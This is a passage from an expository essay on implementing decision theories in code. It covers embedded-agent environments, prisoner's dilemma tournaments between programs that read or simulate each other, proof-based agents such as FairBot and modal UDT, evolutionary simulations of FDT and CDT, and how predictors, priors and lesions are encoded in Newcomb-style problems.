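This aim was modest partly because such agents are hard to write. The robots' language has only four basic instructions, and Botworld's designers admitted that writing out its laws in that language, so that a robot could reason about them, would not be trivial. One forum reader thought that anything involving automated theorem proving or complex planning was out of reach. Botworld specifies the world exactly, but most of the interesting agents were never programmed, so someone still had to work out by argument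 what they would do.

### A proposal modelled on Core War

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a later forum post, proposes a plainer environment modeled on Core War, a programming game in which programs share one stretch of computer memory and try to make each other crash. The author liked that a Core War program has no separate input or output. It can only read a memory location and jump to a different instruction depending on what is there.

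The proposed world is a circular tape of memory slots. Each slot holds a value and two marks, one showing whether the slot is money and the other showing whether an agent is executing it. Instructions refer to slots by relative distance, such as five slots ahead, so an agent can't tell where on the tape she is. Most of the draft instruction set comes from Core War, with additions such as "jump if this slot is money".

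The author wanted this world to meet several requirements:

- It should be able to express the standard dilemmas, including the twin prisoner's dilemma, transparent Newcomb, Death in Damascus and the "5 and 10" problem.
- Agents should be able to discover what situation they are in, because the same agent has to face many dilemmas.
- A user should be able to swap one agent for another in the same environment and compare how many dollars each collects.
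- A reliable predictor should be able to exist inside the world.
- Designers should submit agents for scoring in hidden environments as well as public ones, so that they can't tailor an agent to the test.

In the 5 and 10 problem, an agent may take $5 or $10. This simple choice can go wrong if she decides by proving things about her own code. Once she has a proof that she will take the $5, she can prove any statement of the form "if I take the $10, then…", because its first half is false. She can prove that taking the $10 would bring her nothing, and this could be her reason for taking the $5.

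The second requirement separates the proposal from everything in the earlier sections. EDT and CDT solvers receive the probabilities, and the program search receives the whole environment function. Here an agent would have to find the predictor's code in memory, work out that it copies and runs other programs, and infer that one-boxing leads it to open the better box. The proposal's five-step sketch of such an agent leaves three steps unexplained, introducing each with "somehow".

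The predictor is also hard to program. It must find the agent, copy her, isolate the copy, run it without entering an endless loop, and then release the right amount of money. A simulator inside the world is always too small to simulate that world perfectly. The author considered giving the predictor ten turns for each of the agent's, protecting its memory, or placing it outside the world. The last option would be the easiest to program, but it would give up part of the project's purpose.

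The author also listed ways the project might fail. Marking the spot where an agent starts might already solve the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding where the agent ends and the world begins. The agents' designer also sits safely outside the world. The author thought the most likely failure was that only automated search would find successful agents, and that nobody would understand how they worked. A commenter objected that collecting dollars also needs a built-in rule about where each agent's boundary lies, and proposed that agents instead try to change the world in some particular way. A reply suggested letting them paint the money their own colour.

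The post gives a plan and some fragments of pseudocode, but no working automaton or contest results. Even so, its requirements are stricter than any that the working tools in earlier sections meet.

### Programs that read each other's code

A contest between programs is much simpler to set up. Two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Each program is therefore both an agent and a predictor, which is why *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the game analogous to Newcomb's problem.

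Game theorists discussed the idea in the 1980s and soon found a program that can safely cooperate. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later gave the name "program equilibrium" to any pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the code-comparing program form such an equilibrium, even though they cooperate in a game played only once.

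Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Its weakness is that it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if a comment is added to one of them, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy behaves.

In 2013 a member of LessWrong held a tournament to see what people would submit. The entries were functions written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each played one round against every other entry and had ten seconds to answer. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff it would have had for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to answer. The prize was half a bitcoin.

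*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. A commenter then reran the tournament 100 times.

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | chose at random with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
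| THE BLACK KNIGHT | chose at random with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | tried to mimic opponents, but defected every time in the official run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three entrants | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | about 26 each |

The official ranking depended partly on luck. Three programs that behaved identically finished up to four points apart, and rpglover64's coin-tosser scored six points above its long-run average. The two programs that did best over the reruns almost always defected.

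That result reflects the field of entrants more than the merits of defection. Another commenter found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's entry would always have cooperated with a program that only defects. Nobody had submitted such a program. Several entrants didn't know Scheme well and ran out of time to write what they had planned. One had written a variation on PrudentBot, a program from the theoretical work described below, but it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's `eval` command. The program that came last searched its opponent's text for words like "quine" and "thread".

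Quinn chose the nine-second wait deliberately, because many programs ran their opponents to see what they would do. A program that ran Quinn's entry more than once would use up its own ten seconds and score nothing, instead of the point it would have got from mutual defection. Quinn gained nothing directly from this, but lowering a rival's score makes sense in a tournament with one prize. It doesn't in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player cares only about her own payoff.

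### A contest in which programs could only simulate

The organiser of a second tournament in 2014 changed the rules. Matches now lasted 100 rounds, and programs written in Haskell had five seconds per round. Programs could no longer read each other's code, but they could run an opponent with any history they chose and see how it responded. Each program scored 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored nothing. After every program had played every other, the organiser's code removed the lower-scoring half and repeated the process until it had a winner or a tie.

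Eleven programs took part in 1,000 runs of this tournament. In 963 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the final, cooperated throughout and tied. TatForTit won another 32 by defecting near the end of its matches. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied in the remaining five, so they shared first place overall. Chance had very little effect on the results, unlike the year before.

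The leading programs each used simulations to find out whether their opponent would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and usually defected if it wouldn't.

Simulating later rounds also solves an old problem with matches of known length. A player can defect safely in the last round, which gives her opponent a reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. One participant described a program that prevents this. It defects for the rest of the match once either player has defected. In round 98, it also simulates the last two rounds and defects at once if the opponent would defect in either. An opponent who defects in round 98 gains 2 points but loses 2 in each of the two remaining rounds. One who plans to defect later faces defection from round 98 on. The best reply is therefore to cooperate in all 100 rounds.

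These simulations end because each looks further ahead in a match that has a last round. The one-shot game has no later round, so two programs that simulate each other regress endlessly, as the program-search essay acknowledged. Even time limits on simulations can cause trouble when nested. The 2014 organiser's code at first mishandled nested limits, so one test program beat another by 500 points to 0.

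### Proof instead of simulation

Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress by having programs look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot and get cooperation in return.

When FairBot meets FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s implies that they cooperate. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of S, so the system can prove the "if" statement and therefore S. Both programs find the proof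 and cooperate.

The same result comes out of a calculation that a computer can do quickly. Write □S for "there is a proof of S". FairBot's rule is then

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

We evaluate such statements at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □S counts as true if S is true at every lower level. The real answer is the statement's value once it stops changing from level to level.

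Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □ statement is true there and both FairBots cooperate. At level 1, each finds that the other cooperated at level 0, so it cooperates too. The same happens at every later level, because each finds that the other cooperated at all lower levels. FairBot also cooperates at level 0 against DefectBot, which always defects. From level 1 on, FairBot defects because it finds that DefectBot defected at level 0.

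Because of Löb's theorem, such programs tend to do whatever they are written to do on finding a proof. Suppose a program cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects. Two copies of it both defect at level 0, and each later level repeats that answer, so they end in mutual defection even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which requires two proofs before it cooperates. The first is a proof in arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second is a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, in a slightly stronger system that adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. In the calculation, using the stronger system means ignoring level 0.

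| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to cooperate with a copy of itself. At level 0, PrudentBot cooperates even with DefectBot. If its second check included that level, the copy would fail the check, and the two would defect against each other from level 1 onwards.

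Barasz and colleagues use the name modal agents for programs whose choices depend only on what can be proved about their opponents. Two such programs can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or somewhat different axioms, because their choices don't depend on the text of each other's code. Nobody found a best modal agent, and the paper describes several obstacles to defining "best".

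### UDT as a search for proofs

Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks matches between modal agents, and MIRI researchers extended it in Haskell to include a version of UDT. Modal UDT, as they called it, works like this:

```
for payoff in best_to_worst:
    for act in acts:
        if provable("if I choose act, I get payoff"):
            return act
return default
```

The researchers tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if it is provable in arithmetic that the agent will take one box. They had already worked out a proof on a whiteboard of what modal UDT would do, but the program gave a different answer, which was that the agent falls back on her default act, whatever it is. When they rechecked their proof, they found a mistake, and the corrected proof agreed with the program.

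The level-by-level method shows how the answer arises. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in plain arithmetic and tries one-boxing before two-boxing.

| Level | Act | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | two boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

At level 0 everything is provable, so the agent takes the first act on her list. At level 1 she can "prove" that if she two-boxes, she gets $1,001,000, because she hasn't two-boxed at any lower level and the statement is vacuously true. By level 4, each act has led to two different payoffs, so no statement linking an act to a payoff holds at every lower level, and she takes her default act.

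Even if her default is to take one box, the box is empty and she leaves with nothing. She reaches the default only after failing to find a proof, and arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, so the predictor can't prove that she will one-box. The result is odder if she tries two-boxing first, because she then takes one box whatever her default is. She can prove only that taking one box brings her $0, and her code makes her act on the first proof she finds.

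None of this happens in the `newcomb` function from the program-search essay, where the predictor calls the agent's policy and immediately gets the right answer. In both programs, the predictor has complete access to the agent's code, but it uses that access differently.

### What a clock changes

A program that searched for proofs would need a limit on its search. To defect, FairBot has to establish that no proof of cooperation exists, and it could search forever without doing so. A respondent in *Algorithmic formalization of FDT* notes that modal UDT as stated would need a "hypercomputer", a machine more powerful than any real one, though bounded variants exist. The Haskell code computes the levels instead of searching, but this works only for problems that someone has written as formulas about provability.

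The natural remedy is a FairBot that checks every proof up to some fixed length and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues say that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops the bounded version of Löb's theorem that this requires. The result covers programs that are very different from each other. But the limit needed depends on how long the proof is, and the number of possible proofs to search grows very rapidly with their length.

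The ten-second limit therefore changes which strategies work. Quinn's program spoiled its opponents' simulations by waiting nine seconds before defecting. The wait would achieve nothing against an idealised FairBot, which could use a short proof to establish that the program defects, without running it. Two simple programs that simulate each other both time out in the tournament and score nothing, while two FairBots cooperate. An entrant in 2013 had to consider processor time, bugs and the habits of people who don't know Scheme. These mattered for winning, but PrudentBot's strengths and weaknesses had little effect on the scores.

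### Populations of agents

Topper makes decision theories compete with each other. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs 100 times per generation. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring those that earned most, and removes 1%, favouring those that earned least. It also changes 0.1% of them to a random type. The competitors are FDT agents, CDT agents and a few simpler types. Topper explains EDT at length but leaves it out of the simulations because of its problems and its unpopularity.

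The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents follow CDT and always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of her opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents assume that any two of them who receive the same signal will make the same choice. They work out that they should cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise.

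In the first generation, FDT agents earned 6.8 on average, CDT agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents went on to dominate. When the signal was only 60% accurate, FDT agents never cooperated and did no better than CDT agents, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to eventually take over. FDT agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

FDT does well here mostly because of the signal. An agent gives off the signal "FDT" because of her type, and no defector can imitate it. If a single agent could send the FDT signal as reliably as FDT agents do and then always defect, in the first generation she would earn 4 against a CDT agent, 10 against a cooperator and 9.4 against an FDT agent. Her average would be 7.8, a full point more than FDT earns. A simple rule could also match FDT without any decision theory, by sending the FDT signal, cooperating on receiving it and otherwise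 defecting. So could an EDT agent who took her own choice as evidence about other EDT agents. The simulation shows that agents earn more by recognising fellow cooperators if nobody can fake the signal.

Topper also started one run with a large majority of CDT agents, and FDT still won. But FDT agents began to cooperate with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Without the random changes of type, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Those changes push every type towards an equal share regardless of its payoff, and they seem to have raised FDT's share to the point where cooperation could start.

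In the last of Topper's three games, everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average. A third of the agents guess at random, so their guesses average 50. FDT agents assume that all FDT agents will name the same number. CDT agents take account of the random guessers and the FDT agents but, in Topper's code, ignore the other CDT agents. Solving the two equations gives 23.68 for CDT and 21.05 for FDT, which is exactly two thirds of the average. FDT ended with about 78% of the population and CDT with 22%.

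This advantage comes entirely from the instruction to ignore other CDT agents. CDT doesn't require it. A causal theorist believes that her guess won't change anyone else's, but she can still form an accurate opinion of what the others will guess. If both groups forecast everyone correctly, each agent names the number *x* for which

*x* = ⅔ × (⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × *x*)

The solution is 20, so both types name the same number and get the same score. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour in this game is "perhaps rather shallow", but expects that any causal model of the other CDT agents would be imperfect.

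FDT had its largest lead over CDT in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In this test, 3,000 agents, half FDT and half CDT, faced a predictor who was right 99% of the time, with a large prize of 10,000 and a small one of 1,000. FDT agents left the small prize when they saw both boxes full and averaged 9,910, while CDT agents took everything they saw and averaged 1,100. FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations, a population that began with no FDT agents looked the same as one that began evenly split.

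FDT's lead doesn't require such an accurate predictor. If *p* is the accuracy, *H* the large prize and *L* the small one, leaving the small prize is the better policy whenever

(2*p* − 1) × *H* > *p* × *L*

The large prize needs to be only about 1% bigger than the small one at 99% accuracy, but five and a half times as big at 55%. When Topper drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs.

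When both boxes are full, a CDT agent collects 11,000 and an FDT agent collects 10,000. FDT agents still earn more on average because they find both boxes full 99 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for CDT agents. The program copies or removes whole types of agent according to their average earnings across all cases. Selection therefore favors the same policy that the designer in the program search would install, even if she followed CDT.

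## How the link between agent and predictor is written down

In Topper's version of the transparent boxes, every agent of a given type makes the same choice, so one number, 99%, is enough to describe the predictor. That number is not enough if the agent can randomise or has to form beliefs about what she will do. Whoever writes the specification must then decide how the predictor comes to be right, and the advice of some theories depends on that decision.

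### Three ways to write a 99% predictor

A simulation encoding runs the agent's code and flips the result 1% of the time. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* mentions that this kind of randomness is easy to add, and it takes two extra lines:

```
def newcomb_99(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    if flip(0.01):
        prediction = other(prediction)
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
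    act = policy()
    return opaque if act == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

A table encoding, such as the one in Leike and Everitt's notebook, first makes the box full or empty with equal probability, then makes the agent's act match the contents 99% of the time.

In a shared-function encoding, the prediction and the act both depend on a single variable. For Yudkowsky and Soares, this is the output of the agent's decision function. The act always matches that output, and the prediction matches it except in the 1% of cases where a separate "accurate" variable is false. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, draws nearly the same graph with the agent's policy at the top. Because this policy is a physical fact about the agent, the graph is an ordinary causal one and doesn't require a theory of what would follow if a mathematical function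 had a different output. The drawback is that an agent who chooses to take one box is also choosing to have been a one-boxing agent when the predictor examined her.

The encodings give the same results for an agent who always makes the same choice. A one-boxer gets $990,000 on average and a two-boxer gets $11,000. Applying EDT to the table gives the same two figures.

The table's agreement with the other two encodings depends on its 50% prior. In those encodings, 99% is the probability that the prediction is right given what the agent does, while in the table it is the probability that the act matches the box given what the box contains. Suppose only one box in a hundred is full and the table's other entries stay the same. Of 10,000 agents, 100 have a full box, and 99 of them take one box. Another 99 of the 9,900 agents with empty boxes also take one box. One-boxers now find the million only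 half the time, although the "prediction inaccuracy" in the code is still 1%.

### When the agent randomises

Suppose an agent takes one box with probability 60%. The notebook's table has no separate entry for this probability, because its existing entries already imply that she takes one box half the time. To represent her and keep the predictor 99% accurate about both acts, the author would have to recalculate every entry in the table.

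The other encodings can handle her, but the author must decide what the predictor knows about her random numbers. In each case below, the program still flips the prediction 1% of the time.

| What the predictor does | How often the prediction is right | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Runs her code with fresh random numbers | 52% | $598,400 |
| Runs her code with the random numbers she will use | 99% | $598,400 |
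| Works out which act is more likely | 60% | $990,400 |

The code above calls `policy` twice, so each call uses fresh random numbers. In the shared-function encoding, the act and the prediction use the same result, so the predictor is still right 99% of the time. Wolpert and Benford observe in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that an agent who can randomise independently of the prediction can change the predictor's accuracy, as in the first row.

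The first two payoffs are equal because the prediction determines whether she gets the million and her act determines whether she gets the thousand. Her average therefore doesn't depend on how often the prediction and the act match. EDT's advice does depend on this, because taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full when the random numbers are shared. If fresh numbers are drawn instead, EDT recommends taking both boxes to an agent who knows her own policy, as in the earlier example with independent draws.

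A predictor that predicts whichever act is more likely is easy to exploit. An agent who takes one box 51% of the time finds the opaque box full in 99% of cases and also collects the extra $1,000 49% of the time, for an average of $990,490. A search over policies would choose something like this instead of always taking one box. The author can prevent this by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises, but that is an additional rule that "99% accurate" doesn't imply.

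### Why the agent needs a prior over her own act

*Implementing Decision Theory* found that CDT and EDT both need a prior over the agent's own behaviour, but they need it for different reasons.

EDT divides by the probability of the act, so it can't evaluate an act whose probability is zero. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who is certain how many boxes she will take therefore can't evaluate the alternative, and she takes that number, whether it is one or two. If she is at all uncertain, she takes one box in Yudkowsky and Soares's model.

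Their Cosmic Ray problem is meant to show that a little uncertainty doesn't fix this. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes she almost always decides on the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so under EDT she should take the $1, which confirms her belief.

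The trap exists only for a narrow range of priors. If a ray strikes one agent in a million, she falls into the trap only if her initial probability of deciding on the $100 is below about nine in a million. Otherwise she takes the $100, and her opinion of herself improves. This may explain why *Implementing Decision Theory* had trouble finding a description that made EDT do poorly, since the description has to include the bad prior.

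CDT never divides by the probability of the act, but it does need the probability that the box is full. An agent who knows that the predictor is good has to derive that from her beliefs about herself. If she gives probability *r* to taking one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about either act, the box is full with probability

*p* = 0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)

When *r* is one half, so is *p*. The notebook's 50% prior over the contents of the box is therefore also a 50% prior over the agent's own choice. Leike and Everitt explain that the agent must be uncertain about what the environment knows about her. If she knew which act she would take, she could decide to take a different one.

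In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the prior, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of *p*. A CDT agent who understands herself can work out that she will take both boxes and that the predictor has probably foreseen this, so her *p* is 0.01 and she expects $11,000. An author who used the wrong prior would misstate her expected winnings but still get her choice right.

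### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, the prior can reverse CDT's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the agent values survival at $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Death predicts perfectly and waits wherever she will be. Let *s* be her probability of staying in Damascus. It is then also her probability that Death will be there, so CDT computes:

Stay: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000

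Flee: *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

| Her probability of staying | CDT value of staying | CDT value of fleeing | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $99,000 | stay |
| 50% | $500,000 | $499,000 | stay |
| 50.05% | $499,500 | $499,500 | either |
| 90% | $100,000 | $899,000 | flee |

CDT recommends fleeing if she expects to stay, and staying if she expects to flee. EDT and FDT recommend staying whatever she expects, because she dies in either city and staying saves the $1,000.

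A programmer who used the usual 50% prior would not notice the instability. CDT would print "stay", like the other theories, and the test would appear to show that the theories don't differ in this case.

Someone who does notice has to decide what the program should do when its advice changes the belief behind it. The program could ignore the change and leave the agent with a false belief about where she is going. It could keep updating forever, or stop after a fixed number of rounds. Or it could look for a belief that the resulting advice doesn't change, the approach the philosopher James Joyce defends. Under that approach, the agent settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, at which the two cities look equally good, and picks one using numbers that she can't predict but Death can.

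Yudkowsky and Soares object that this agent would refuse a bargain. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give her a real 50% chance of living. CDT values the coin at $499,500 before the price, the same value it already assigns to each city, so she declines and dies. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that the instability comes from the problem itself, because whichever city she chooses, she would have lived if she had gone to the other. Their reply is fair for the choice between cities but doesn't help much with the coin, because she herself believes that she has an even chance of living if she buys it and none if she doesn't.

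### Varying the prior in the precommitment problem

The notebook's contract problem falls between these two cases, since the prior can change what CDT recommends, but only if it is far from the truth. Signing the $300,000 contract and taking one box is worth $700,000 at any prior *p*, because every signer in the notebook gets a full box. Refusing and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars. Under CDT, she should therefore sign only if *p* is below 0.699.

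At *p* = 0.5, the formula gives $501,000 for refusing, which matches the notebook's output. The table below shows what happens if we change only the prior on the hidden state.

| Probability that the box is full | CDT: sign, take one | CDT: refuse, take both | EDT: refuse, take one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $700,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.5 (published) | $700,000 | $501,000 | $990,000 |
| 0.699 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $995,669 |
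| 0.9 | $700,000 | $901,000 | $998,879 |

To have a *p* above 0.699 with a 99% predictor, the agent would have to be at least 70% confident that she would take one box without a contract. A CDT agent who understands herself knows that she wouldn't, so her *p* is 0.01 and the published advice to sign still holds. But she would pay up to $989,000 for the contract, compared with $499,000 at the published prior.

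The last column shows the danger of changing one number in a table. At *p* = 0.01, the EDT agent also prefers to sign, because one-boxers in the altered table find a full box only half the time. Her preference changed because the predictor became less accurate, which the user probably didn't intend. In the notebook, the predictor is also never wrong about agents who sign. If it were wrong about them 1% of the time too, signing would be worth $690,000 and CDT's threshold would fall to 0.689.

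A prior over the agent's own acts can also cover past acts. In Barnett's example, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year, but she can't remember whether she did. She should join if she probably preregistered, but not if she probably didn't. A search over whole policies would pick "preregister, then join", which earns $50, and so would seem to imply that she should join however unlikely it is that she preregistered. Barnett argues that a carefully stated policy-based theory can avoid this result, but the program has to allow for the possibility that the agent didn't follow the best policy earlier.

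### Three kinds of smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is harder to program than any of these, because the lesion has to influence an act that the decision theory is supposed to choose. There are at least three places to put the lesion's influence:

```
# the lesion changes her desires
taste = 1000 if lesion else -1
act   = theory(taste)

# the lesion changes her decision rule
rule  = CDT if flip(0.9 if lesion else 0.2) else EDT
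act   = rule(problem)

# the lesion overrides her choice
choice = theory(problem)
act    = "smoke" if lesion and flip(0.9) else choice
```

Yudkowsky and Soares link the lesion to smoking through desires. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, and the others value it at −$1. The correlation matters only if the agent doesn't know which kind of person she is. An FDT agent reasons that her choice takes effect only if she has the lesion, and that it doesn't change her chance of having it. If that chance is *L*, smoking is better by *L* × $1,000.

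The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that it is unrealistic for someone to choose without knowing her own desires. If she does know them, the tickle defence applies. She can infer from her craving that she has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer, and under EDT she should smoke. An observer who lacks her knowledge of her cravings will still find that smokers get cancer more often.

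More generally, if an agent observes everything that directly influences her act, and each act is still possible, then conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same probabilities. CDT and EDT can disagree only if something that influences her choice is hidden from her.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem is unfair to EDT because the agent's beliefs are false. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. Correcting the agent's beliefs helps only temporarily. If the only smokers are a few people who smoke by accident, equally often with and without the lesion, then smoking is no sign of the lesion, and EDT recommends it to anyone who values it. Nearly all of those people have the lesion, so once they smoke, nearly every smoker has it, and EDT recommends against smoking. If a program kept updating the agent's beliefs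 from the population's behaviour, EDT's recommendation would keep switching, as CDT's does in Damascus.

Having the lesion influence which decision rule the agent follows, as Neal does in one of his cases, avoids the question about cravings. But the agent must then not know which theory she follows, or smoking will again be the right choice under EDT. Comparing theories by average payoff is also misleading under this encoding. CDT agents do much worse on average than EDT agents who refrain, but the lesion causes both the harm and their use of CDT.

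If the lesion overrides the choice, the agent's decision and her act are separate variables, as in the Cosmic Ray problem. Her decision is no evidence about the lesion, so an EDT solver that conditions on the decision recommends smoking. If she expects to decide against smoking, a solver that conditions on the act recommends refraining, because smoking would mean that the lesion had overridden her.

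| What the lesion changes | What EDT needs in order to refrain |
|---|---|
| Her desires | She doesn't know what she wants |
| Her decision rule | She doesn't know which rule she follows |
| The act, after she has chosen | The program conditions on the act, not on the decision |

In all three encodings, CDT recommends smoking to anyone who values it. EDT's well-known failure occurs only if the agent doesn't know something about herself or the program evaluates the wrong variable. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that philosophers should abandon the problem. They prefer XOR blackmail, where they argue that an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if she knows herself perfectly. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post that looks for a stronger version of the lesion problem, calls the original reasons for preferring CDT to EDT largely suspect.

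### Mechanised causal graphs

Several of these disputes depend on whether something influences the agent's act directly or influences the rule that produces it. An ordinary causal graph may have no separate node for the rule, but the mechanised graphs of MacDermott and colleagues give each variable its own mechanism node. The value of that node specifies how likely each value of the variable is, given the variable's direct causes. For example, the mechanism for the prediction is the predictor's method.

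In Newcomb's problem, the important arrows are:

```
decision rule -> act -> payoff
decision rule -> predictor's method -> prediction -> payoff
```

The decision rule does the work of a vague "predisposition" in older graphs. Each theory is then an operation on a particular node:

- EDT conditions on the act. Taking one box is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction, and EDT takes one box.
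- CDT sets the act from outside, which removes the arrow from the rule to the act. The act is then no evidence about the prediction, and CDT takes both boxes.
- FDT sets the rule from outside. The change passes down both lines of arrows, and FDT takes one box.

The same operations explain how a theory can recommend both one-boxing and smoking. When FDT sets the rule, the prediction changes because it is downstream of the rule, but a lesion that shapes the rule is upstream and stays the same. Barnett's policy-based theory reaches the same two recommendations in the same way, with a physical policy in place of the rule. Under a theory that conditions on the rule instead of setting it, the rule would be evidence of the lesion, so the theory would recommend not smoking. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless EDT and think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the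 two seem to disagree only on problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers suspect are badly defined.

Mechanism nodes also prevent a kind of circular definition. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one if and only if the agent will take one box. An agent could decide to take one box exactly when she sees that the second is empty. Any prediction about her would then be wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about her. In the graph, the act and the prediction would influence each other. In code, the program would need each one before it could compute the other. Making the prediction depend on the agent's rule rather than her act removes the circularity. The predictor then predicts what she would do if she saw that the second box was full, which is well defined even if she never sees a full box.

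To give a causal graph meaning, the author has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an intervention on the agent's rule might change only the compiled program in her own machine, or it might change how the twins' common source code compiles everywhere, which changes both programs. MacDermott and colleagues call a model with the first kind of intervention physical and one with the second kind logical. CDT uses physical models and FDT uses logical ones.

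They also describe how to collect the numbers that some of the theories need. For EDT, an experimenter only needs to watch similar agents face the problem and record what they do and what they get. For CDT, the experimenter assigns acts at random, in a way that the predictor can't foresee. This is a practical version of the added line in `newcomb_override`. In Newcomb's problem, the boxes would be full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, so the two-boxers would average $1,000 more. For an updateless version of CDT, the experimenter assigns decision rules at random before the predictor examines anyone. With a 99% predictor, the one-boxers would then average $979,000 more. Nobody knows how to run the corresponding experiment for FDT, because it would have to change the output of a mathematical function everywhere at once.

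## Memory loss and repeated choices: what a simulation counts

Anyone who runs or simulates such an experiment has to decide what counts as one trial. This is trivial if each agent chooses once per run. It becomes a modelling decision if an agent can forget a choice and face it again, because a run can then contain more than one choice.

### When running the code ends the argument

After the columnist Marilyn vos Savant recommended switching doors in the Monty Hall problem, about 10,000 readers of *Parade* magazine wrote in, most to say she was wrong (Wikipedia, *Monty Hall problem*).

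The mathematician Paul Erdős is the best-known person to have been convinced by a simulation. Vazsonyi, in *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, recalls telling him during a visit that the contestant should switch. According to *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, Erdős called the answer impossible and grew angry at a formal proof. He conceded only after watching hundreds of simulated games in which switching won twice as often as staying. But the Wikipedia article reports that many people rejected the answer even after seeing simulations.

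The Monty Hall simulation is good evidence because both sides of the dispute were asking how often a switcher wins. To answer that, a programmer has to specify how the host picks a door to open. If the host always avoids the car, switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which is two games in three.

Changing a line of the program can change the answer. Suppose the contestant picks the middle door in 900 games, and the car is behind each door in 300 of them. The table covers the games in which the host opens the left door and reveals no car.

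| Host's rule | Games | Won by switching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the car, picks at random if he has a choice | 450 | 300 | 2/3 |
| Avoids the car, opens the left door whenever he can | 600 | 300 | 1/2 |
| Opens the left or right door at random | 300 | 150 | 1/2 |

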